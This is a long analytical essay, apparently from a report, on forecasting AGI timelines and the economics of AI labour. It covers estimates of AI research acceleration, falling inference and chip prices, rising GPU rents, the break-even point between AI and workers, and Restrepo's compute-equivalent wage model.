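Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, in which case its pace would overstate the acceleration at the frontier. METR's report offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

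Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The unredacted evidence METR saw may well be stronger, but readers have to trust METR on that.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. The safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. According to iXBT, DeepMind surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 percent of changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

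DeepMind's index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 2026 and 0.118 points per month afterwards, a 30 percent increase in the rate that was not statistically significant. With so few months of data, DeepMind could easily miss a real acceleration of that size. The increase is at the low end of METR's range and close to the factor of 1.4 for all developers, so the two reports are compatible if AI research has sped up moderately across the industry and more at Anthropic.

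Google's executives have made stronger claims than those in its safety report. When the company released Argon, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was getting onto a path to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). DeepMind may have sped up between October and late November, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence of this than an index would be.

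Even if METR's estimate is right, a late forecast doesn't become a very early one without further acceleration. Suppose someone in November 2026 thinks AGI is 14 years away at the old pace, which puts it in late 2040. A steady doubling of the pace moves that date to late 2033. A factor of 1.3 moves it to 2037, and a factor of 3 to mid-2031. To reach 2027 or 2028, the forecaster also has to believe that the pace will keep rising, which Erdil doubts, or that much less than 14 years of progress remains.

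### Does it work on real tasks?

Faster progress on tests would matter less if the tests had little to do with work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

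On its own, that 33-fold gap would delay AGI by only about five doublings, which take 20 months at the recent four-month pace and just under three years at seven months. Part of the gap exists because METR timed people who were new to the software. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the late forecasters will probably be right. But four months is too short to establish a trend, and researchers may respond to better models by giving them harder tasks.

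Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend on staff, experiments and running AI for their researchers. If spending caused much of the acceleration, the acceleration will last only as long as spending keeps growing.

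In Hong's November test at Epoch, no model met the standard for employees on any task. The result is directly relevant to Patel's argument because much of the work was research. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Patel could accept the reuse of ideas, since AI research supposedly rewards combining old ones. Settling for a first attempt is harder to reconcile with the persistence Patel sees in mathematics, where a model can check whether it has succeeded. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious flaw in an automated researcher choosing what to try next.

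There is good evidence that AI speeds up well-specified work. Early dates also require AI to learn to judge which research is worth doing, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Incentives and track records

AI companies gain investors, customers and recruits if people believe that AGI is close. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR did its review while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Fast progress also invites regulation, though, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was then calling for the industry to slow down. DeepMind's finding came from a safety assessment, where reporting an acceleration could have created new obligations for the company. Groups that warn about AI also get more attention when they forecast early dates.

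Forecasts based on secret evidence are a bigger problem than forecasters' motives. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an October interview in which Patel recalled someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. That person claimed to have inside information but would not say what it was. Outsiders can give such a forecast very little weight, even if it is sincere.

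Forecasters have long expected AGI too soon. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic but concedes it had not yet happened everywhere, according to Mowshowitz's summary of an interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Patel once suggested to the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson that an AI able to win Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be just another benchmark, and Patel acknowledges in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right.

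Other forecasts have been far too late. Respondents in the 2016 survey expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest, in about 2050, but it did so in 2025. Even the AI Futures Project was too cautious about the speed-up it now infers from METR's report. In August Kokotajlo, who had the project's most aggressive forecast, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Erdil has also changed his forecast. In an earlier interview with Patel, he defended the view that full automation of remote work was another 30 years away.

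Forecasters have recently tended to expect AI to pass particular tests later than it did, and to overestimate how soon passing them would change ordinary work. Economic forecasts depend on the second kind of judgment. AI's repeated success on benchmarks earlier than predicted is therefore a reason to expect more capable models soon, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for them to replace workers.

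## How fast is compute getting cheaper, and which price matters?

Whether capable models replace workers also depends on how much the models cost to run. Forecasters use at least four prices: the price of a chip relative to the operations it can do, the price of a fixed level of AI performance, the cost of completing a task with the best available model, and the hourly rent of a chip. In 2026 these prices did not all move in the same direction.

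Suppose AI does a task for $1,000 today. If the cost falls only as fast as chips improve, at about 30 percent more operations per dollar each year, the task will cost about $350 in four years. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, which is Epoch's estimate for a fixed level of performance, the task will cost less than four cents.

Simple arithmetic connects the prices. Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. Before the seller adds a margin,

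$$\text{cost of a task}=\frac{\text{rent per chip-hour}}{\text{operations per chip-hour}}\times\text{operations per token}\times\text{tokens per task}$$

A model that needs 200 billion operations per token, running on Nvidia's H100 chip at a tenth of its maximum speed, would cost about $2.20 per million tokens if the chip rents for $3.99 an hour. If the next version needs a third of the operations per token but uses ten times as many tokens to reason through a task, the cost per token falls by two-thirds while the cost of a finished task more than triples.

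### Operations per dollar

The 2026 paper *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* cites Epoch's estimate that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, deliver about 30 percent more operations per dollar each year. At that rate, the price of an operation halves every 2.6 years, which is almost exactly what Cotra assumed in 2020.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the chips that most AI companies use. The speed of these chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled about every five years. Together, these trends imply roughly 40 percent more operations per dollar each year. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies nearly twice as much progress in speed. But it compares older chips doing 16-bit arithmetic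 with newer ones doing 4-bit arithmetic, and chipmakers can't keep reducing the number of bits.

All these rates are for chips running at full speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip often waits for data from memory, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth (how fast data can reach the chip) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Chip prices doubled every five years, so bandwidth per dollar doubled only about once a decade. An economist who uses operations per dollar alone is probably too optimistic about how much hardware will lower the price of AI work.

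Chips still have a lot of room to improve. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch's growth model, starts from an H100 that costs $40,000 and does about $10^{18}$ operations a year per dollar of its price. It puts the maximum at $10^{23}$, based on limits to energy efficiency. That 100,000-fold improvement would take 44 years at 30 percent a year, though the paper notes that other bottlenecks might come first.

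### The price of a fixed level of performance

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks since 2023. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, 8 percent of the original cost remains after a year, which is a 13-fold fall.

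Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold, so this case is far from typical.

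The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the decline slows steadily between those points, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years and only another 22-fold in the next two, even if the rate then stays at 4.7-fold. Extending a 13-fold annual decline from today's best model to 2035 would therefore be a mistake.

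Epoch's figure also leaves out much of what a business pays for. One reader of the summary pointed to failed attempts, the software around the model and the person who signs off the result, and expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly. Some of the measured decline may also come from developers tuning models to well-known tests, although Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that this can't explain all of it.

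Another reader objected that prices may have fallen further than costs, because investors are covering AI companies' losses. The objection is fair, but even a large subsidy would explain only part of the fall. A price that falls 13-fold a year for three years falls about 2,200-fold in total. If companies had charged their full costs in 2023 and charged only a tenth of them now, costs would still have fallen about 220-fold, or about sixfold a year.

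The comparison with older technologies is less exact. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch's series for compute ends in 2001, its series for electricity ends in 1973, and its AI prices from before 2023 are extrapolations.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on science, mathematics and software engineering tests by their prices, so a model that reasoned for longer counted as more expensive. Their main estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Including all models almost halves the rate.

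A much lower estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, which uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The method is a hedonic regression, which economists use to separate changes in price from changes in quality:

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

Here *p* is a model's price per token and θ is its capability, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. β measures how much more sellers charge for more capable models, and δ tracks the price of a constant level of capability from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of constant capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. After two years, the price would be 36 percent of its original level at Zhu's central rate and 0.6 percent at Epoch's.

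Epoch follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu averages over every model on sale. This difference can explain only part of the gap between their estimates, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest token from any model above a fixed level of capability, and its price fell only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the level. Much of the rest may arise because Epoch prices answers instead of tokens and searches over reasoning settings as well as models. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu finds that prices fell sevenfold a year, and more than 20-fold when the models are weighted by how much people used them.

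All of the decline in Zhu's main index happened in 2025, and half of it came in two months, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although a modest decline is within the margin of error.

Existing models became only 7 percent cheaper a year, because most of the improvement comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices in the consumer price index by tracking existing products. If it does the same for AI, official figures will leave out most of the fall in price and understate the growth in real output.

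### How much comes from software?

Gundlach and colleagues use the prices of open-weight models to estimate the contribution of better algorithms. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep sellers' margins thin. Dividing the fall in the models' prices by the improvement in hardware leaves a threefold gain a year from algorithms. Combined with Epoch's estimate that chips improve by 30 percent a year, this explains about a fourfold annual fall in price. The rest of the 5- to 10-fold decline presumably comes mostly from shrinking margins. Margins can't shrink forever, so fourfold is the safer number for a long forecast.

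Software progress in training is a different quantity, and it seems to be faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI put models on a common capability scale and compared their scores with the compute used to train them. They estimated how much more compute and better software each contributed to improvement at the frontier, and found that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

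A sixfold annual gain halves the compute required in less than five months. In 2020, Cotra assumed that this would take two to three years. If Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, the faster gain means that effective compute doubles about 3.5 times a year instead of 1.3, and that reaching a target ten million times beyond today's largest training budget takes less than seven years instead of 18.

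Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives software even more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $280 million on H100s at $3.99 an hour, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. That is a small part of Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

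Kaplan's comparison of older models supports the claim. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular skills. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without changing its pretraining loss.

Some of this progress shifted costs from training to use. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. A large part of o1's advantage came from reasoning at length before answering, and users pay for that reasoning with every answer. Estimates of software progress based only on training compute include the gain but leave out this added cost. An economist who applied the sixfold figure to the cost of running AI would greatly underestimate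 the cost of AI workers.

### The best model stays expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as a fixed level of performance got cheaper. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. In the most extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

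The best models were still expensive in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a broad index of tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about a third as much as Fable 5 and scored 61, compared with 66 for Fable 5.1. Paying more for those few extra points makes sense only when the work can't be done without them.

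No good monthly series exists for the cost of finished work. Zhu tried to build one, but some versions rise, others fall, and every margin of error includes zero change. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis, which tests models, had counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months.

The price of fixed performance is falling rapidly, which benefits companies automating work that last year's models could already do. A company that needs this year's best model has to pay the frontier price or wait, but the wait may be short. Redwood Research calculated the length of tasks AI can handle when its cost must stay below a set fraction of a human worker's. Even under tight caps, that length doubled about every three months. The estimate may be too favourable because, among tasks of the same length, AI may succeed mostly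 on the cheaper ones. Still, it suggests that high frontier prices delay automation by months more often than by years.

### Chip rents rose in 2026

GPU rental prices fell in 2025 and rose in 2026 for all but the oldest chips. IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists for the H100, and the investor Tunguz followed an index for Nvidia's newer B200. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked posted prices at 75 providers.

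| Chip | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, reserved from Amazon | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +21% | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +33% | IntuitionLabs |
| B200, index | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (April 2026) | +114% | Tunguz |
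| Median, chips from 2024 or later | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% | Sarı |
| Median, chips from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% | Sarı |
| Median, older chips | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% | Sarı |

The 157 percent rise exaggerates the change because the B200 had barely reached the market in October 2024, so the two medians cover different chips. The H100 figures are better evidence because they compare the same chip at the same provider. The H100's speed hasn't changed, so an operation on a rented H100 has become more expensive. A customer who moves to a B200 can still pay less per operation, because it does more than twice as many operations per hour as an H100.

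An H100 rented out constantly at $3.99 an hour brings in about $35,000 a year, close to the $40,000 purchase price that GATE assumes. A chip design from 2022 would normally be losing value quickly by now. The H100 can earn this much only because customers can't get enough newer chips.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported early in 2026 that H100 rents were up 40 percent and attributed the rise to a surge in demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a quarter, open models were spreading, and newly funded AI companies were looking for chips. Tunguz found that jumps in B200 rents coincided with or followed major model releases, as one would expect if new abilities bring in new work, although a few episodes can't prove that they do. Cheaper tokens did not relieve the pressure on rents. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more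 than 25-fold in a year.

Memory also became scarcer, and SemiAnalysis found that the same demand had pushed up the prices of DRAM and NAND, the main types of memory and storage chip. Memory may also limit how many AI workers can exist at once. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates from memory supply that chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models.

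Expensive electricity has little direct effect on the price of renting a chip. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its power costs around $600 a year, less than 2 percent of the rent. But a power shortage can raise rents a great deal if new chips sit idle because data centres lack the electricity to run them.

### Expecting AGI raises rents before it lowers them

Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the supply of compute can't respond quickly when companies suddenly want more. The rent per chip is roughly what customers spend on compute divided by the number of chips in service. Suppose spending doubles within a year because many people come to believe that AGI is near, while suppliers can add only 40 percent more chips. Rents then rise by 43 percent. If the higher rents attract enough investment to triple the number of chips over the following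 years, and spending stays at its doubled level, rents fall to less than half their original level.

Roughly the first half of this story seems to be happening. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that everyone in the industry, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, feels they are in a race. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year, and in 2026 demand still outgrew it. The investment that should eventually bring rents down is also under way. Epoch finds that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026.

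It is hard to tell how much of the demand comes from belief in AGI. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and part of that served paying customers. Anthropic's revenue growth shows that people wanted the models for work the models could already do. Belief in AGI probably has more effect on how much investors put into new AI companies and how much compute those companies reserve before they have customers.

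A forecast with AGI in 2028 should therefore not simply extend a long-run trend in compute prices by two years. If many companies share the forecaster's expectation, chips will be scarce just when machines first become able to do most work, and high rental prices will slow the use of those machines. If AGI arrives much later than those companies expect, the chips they ordered will be cheap to rent for users with more ordinary needs.

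## When does it become cheaper to use AI than to pay a worker?

A firm can save money by automating a task once the machine costs less than the worker's pay for doing it. If the task takes α units of compute, each unit costs *P* and a person earns *w* for the same work, the break-even point is where

$$\alpha P = w$$

If the machine costs $c_0$ today and that cost falls by a factor of *g* every year, the wait until break-even is

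$$t = \frac{\ln(c_0/w)}{\ln g}$$

An AI system that initially costs 1,000 times a worker's wage would match that wage after about 2.7 years if its cost fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch measured for a fixed level of performance. It would take 3.9 years if the cost fell sixfold a year, and about 23 years if it fell 1.35-fold a year, an illustrative rate for when chips improve but software does not.

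A starting cost of 1,000 times the wage is plausible. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle running o3 on ARC-AGI, which is about 1,000 times what a person on $36 an hour would earn in five minutes.

| Annual fall in cost | Wait from 10 times the wage | Wait from 1,000 times | Wait from 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
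| 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 17 years | 35 years |
| 1.35-fold | 7.7 years | 23 years | 46 years |

The 1.49-fold row comes from Epoch AI's Venkat Somala, who lists an average gain of 49 percent a year in performance per dollar for the AI chips that companies buy. Rising wages make little difference, since pay growth of 2 percent a year would only shorten the 23-year wait to just under 22 years.

The fast rows are too optimistic for the largest gaps. Epoch's data suggest that the annual fall slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years. If it then stays at 4.7-fold, a thousandfold gap still closes in 2.7 years, but a millionfold gap takes 7.1 years instead of 5.4.

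The arrival date of AGI affects the break-even date more in some of these rows than in others. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and costs 1,000 times the wage, and its cost falls only because hardware gets 1.35 times cheaper each year. It breaks even in 2051. If AGI arrives in 2040 instead and needs the same amount of compute, chips will already be 37 times cheaper than in 2028, so it starts at 27 times the wage and still breaks even in 2051. But if the cost falls 13-fold a year, AGI breaks even within three years of arriving, so the break-even date depends almost entirely on the arrival date.

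### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

The simple condition leaves out the person who checks the machine's work and the cost of whatever that person misses. With those included, AI is cheaper when

$$c + v + f\,w + e\,D < w$$

Here *c* is the cost of compute, *v* is the cost of checking, *f* is the chance that the checker rejects the work and someone has to redo it, *e* is the extra risk (compared with a human worker) that a mistake gets through, and *D* is the damage such a mistake does.

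For example, a worker might earn $100 for a task that AI could also do. Checking the AI's result costs $20. The checker rejects one result in five, and having the worker redo those adds an average of $20 per task. An extra 1 percent of results contain a missed mistake that costs $3,000, which adds an average of $30. These costs total $70, so AI is cheaper only if the compute costs less than $30. If the compute starts at $100,000 per task, these costs modestly lengthen the wait until AI is cheaper, from 2.7 to 3.2 years if the cost of compute falls 13-fold a year, and from 23 to 27 years if it falls 1.35-fold. But if a missed mistake costs $6,000, the other costs reach $100, and AI is no cheaper than the worker even when compute is free.

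The costs of checking and errors also limit how much a firm can save. In the $3,000 case, the firm can never save more than $30 per task, however cheap compute becomes, unless the model becomes more reliable. An economist who treats the price of compute as the whole cost of AI labour may get the break-even date about right but greatly overstate the saving.

Firms can automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that this is often the cheapest arrangement, even in the long run. For example, if four fifths of insurance claims are routine, an insurer might use a model to settle those and leave the rest to people, because making the model reliable on the hard claims would cost more than the workers' wages.

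### From computer vision to software agents

Early studies of AI and jobs mostly measured exposure, meaning whether AI could affect a task. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that exposure can't predict how fast automation will happen, and asked instead which tasks would be worth automating. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were already well understood.

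A study summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) found that AI would be cheaper than workers for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks. Most of the systems would save money only if a single system served a whole sector, or the whole economy, over the internet. Developing a vision system costs much the same whether one workplace uses it or a thousand. If a system costs $100,000 a year to develop and maintain and saves each workplace $5,000 in wages, at least 20 workplaces have to share it to cover its cost.

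*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later paper from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, which also produced the 2024 study, measures how hard each vision task is by counting the separate judgments it takes and the possible answers to each. Checking whether 20 things are working takes 20 judgments with two answers each, while sorting animals into 500 species takes one judgment with 500 answers. The paper covers more than 420 tasks and counts only the share of working time that people spend on the visual part. It finds that a firm building its own systems could profitably automate about 11 percent of the exposed pay, and that the share is far higher when the whole economy uses the same system. The initial estimates of difficulty came from ChatGPT, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

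Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, in which some of the 2024 study's researchers summarise their work, predicts that firms will first quickly automate the tasks where it is already profitable. Progress will then slow, because automating the remaining tasks depends on lower costs or new business models. The waiting-time formula implies the same pattern, since the waiting time is zero for tasks where AI already costs less than the wage.

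By 2026 the 23 percent figure is mostly of historical interest, because it describes systems that developers build for one purpose. General-purpose models already serve the whole economy over the internet, and the companies that sell them spread the development cost over a huge number of tasks. But businesses still have to connect a model to their own records and reorganise the work around it, and a small firm has few tasks to spread that expense over.

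One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports a 2026 finding by Epoch that Claude Opus 4.7 could work alone for 14 hours and build a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The tokens cost $251. At $100 an hour, the engineers would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or 32 to 271 times as much.

The model used about $18 of tokens an hour, which is more than many workers earn. It was still cheap per task because it finished roughly 6 to 49 times as fast as an engineer. On tasks that a model does no faster than a person, the same hourly cost would save money only where workers earn more than $18 an hour.

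Checking the model's work changes this comparison a lot. If an engineer spends two days reviewing the package, the review costs $1,600, more than six times as much as the tokens, though the total is still far below $8,000. If only one attempt in ten is good enough and someone reviews all ten, the tokens cost $2,510 and the reviews cost $16,000. Using the model then costs more than an engineer who needs two weeks, but far less than one who needs seventeen.

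Software is also a favourable case for AI, because tests can catch many mistakes automatically. For work like the staff tasks on which every model fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, a low token price is weak evidence that a firm can do without the worker.

### Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage

The break-even condition so far takes the wage and the price of compute as given. But machines change both if they do a large part of the economy's work. Restrepo models where wages end up.

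In the model, people and machines can substitute for each other within each type of work. The amount of work ω that gets done is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute that goes to that work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of labour. A worker who does a job with an α of 20 therefore saves the economy 20 units of compute, which machines can use elsewhere.

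Most people can do several kinds of work. An accountant might be able to do bookkeeping, which takes a machine 1 unit of compute per hour, tax planning, which takes 5, and the untangling of a disputed bankruptcy, which takes 20. Restrepo defines the compute-equivalent value of a skill *s* as the highest of these numbers:

$$\text{CEU}(s) = \max_{\omega \in \Omega(s)} \alpha(\omega)$$

Ω(*s*) is the set of work that people with skill *s* can do. The accountant's value is 20 because, once machines can do everything, the accountant is most useful doing the work that saves the most compute.

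If growth depends on every kind of work, machines eventually do some of each. Total output then becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

where *H(s)* is the number of people with each skill and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. In this equation people and compute simply add up, so a person is worth a fixed amount of compute.

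Wages follow directly:

$$W(s) = A \times \text{CEU}(s)$$

Human labour stays valuable as long as compute has other uses. If 20 units of compute can do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce 50 cents of output elsewhere, the accountant earns $10 an hour. Employers wouldn't pay more, because compute would do the same work for $10, and competition between them would bid up any lower wage.

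Labour's share of income nevertheless approaches zero. If an economy has 2,000 units of compute and 100 such accountants, whose combined work is equivalent to another 2,000 units, the accountants earn half of all income. If compute grows tenfold, output rises 5.5-fold and their share drops to 9 percent. If it grows a hundredfold, their share drops to 1 percent, although their wage stays at $10.

The economy may be able to keep growing without more of some kinds of work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance, which Restrepo calls supplementary. People may always do some of this work, but the cost of the compute that could replace them still limits their wages, because employers have a reason to automate once pay exceeds that cost.

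Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that these results apply to a world with abundant compute. Such a world may be some way off even if AGI is close.

 

Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second and that the world's computers could do about $10^{21}$ at their peak, a figure from a 2023 source. At the low brain estimate, 3.5 billion workers do the equivalent of $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations per second, 3,500 times as much as all those computers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, compute would match the workforce, and labour's share would fall to half, in about 2030, or in about 2036 with the high brain estimate. These dates are very rough because nobody knows whether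 an AGI would need as much computation as a brain. The formula also holds only once machines do some of every kind of essential work.

### Two transitions

On the way to that world, either chips or know-how can hold automation back. Restrepo works out both cases.

In a compute-binding transition, people know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Firms automate each skill's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. While machines take over a task, the wage for that skill falls gradually, at the same rate as the value of compute, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Firms automate the skill's most compute-intensive task only when the wage equals the cost of doing it by machine. Wages never jump, and total wages rise throughout the transition.

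In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that task drops at once. Wages for the skill can jump up if automation raises the economy's productivity enough to increase demand for the skill's other tasks, or down if the gain is small. The wage always drops when the last task is automated, because workers immediately lose the premium they earned for doing something essential that nobody else could do.

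The break-even condition explains the difference. When compute is scarce, firms automate once the machine's cost has fallen to the wage, so the switch does not cause a sudden drop in the wage. When compute is plentiful, the machine may cost a small fraction of the wage as soon as it can do the job, so the wage could drop sharply.

Restrepo's model suggests that a later AGI could affect workers more abruptly than an early one, though Restrepo doesn't compare arrival dates. Suppose the compute to replace a worker on $40 an hour would cost $160 an hour in 2028 and halves in price every year. If AGI arrives in 2028, firms wait until 2030, when the compute costs $40, and the wage then falls to $20 in 2031 and $10 in 2032. If AGI arrives in 2032, the wage falls from $40 to $10 at once. *Counting AGIs* similarly argues that if AGI is expensive to run, few copies will exist and little will change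 immediately, while cheap AGI would bring sudden change.

The late case is more abrupt, but not necessarily worse overall. The worker in the late case earns $40 an hour throughout 2030 and 2031, while the worker in the early case is already taking pay cuts. But the late case removes the warning that a slowly falling wage gives, and the chance to retrain or pay off a mortgage during that time.

The inference could also fail. For these transitions, Restrepo assumes that the compute a task needs drops from infinity to its final value in one step. In practice, AI abilities tend to start out expensive and get cheaper, as with the puzzles o3 solved. An AGI that arrives in 2040 and at first needs a whole data centre to replace one lawyer would spread gradually, even if chips were plentiful. An early AGI could also run on software so efficient that compute would not be scarce.

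The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and rising chip rents are consistent with that. Yet a model that does $8,000 of engineering work for $251 was far cheaper than a worker as soon as it could do the job, which looks like the case where algorithms, rather than compute, are the constraint. If only compute were scarce, buyers should have bid up its price until such bargains disappeared. That probably hasn't happened because many firms have a greater shortage of reliable models and people to check the output than of tokens.

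### How many AI workers could the chips run?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how much work the chips now on order could do. Because chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, they started with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be built with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code.

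Epoch AI estimates that the chips in its analysis could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, equal in hours to 8 billion full-time workers.

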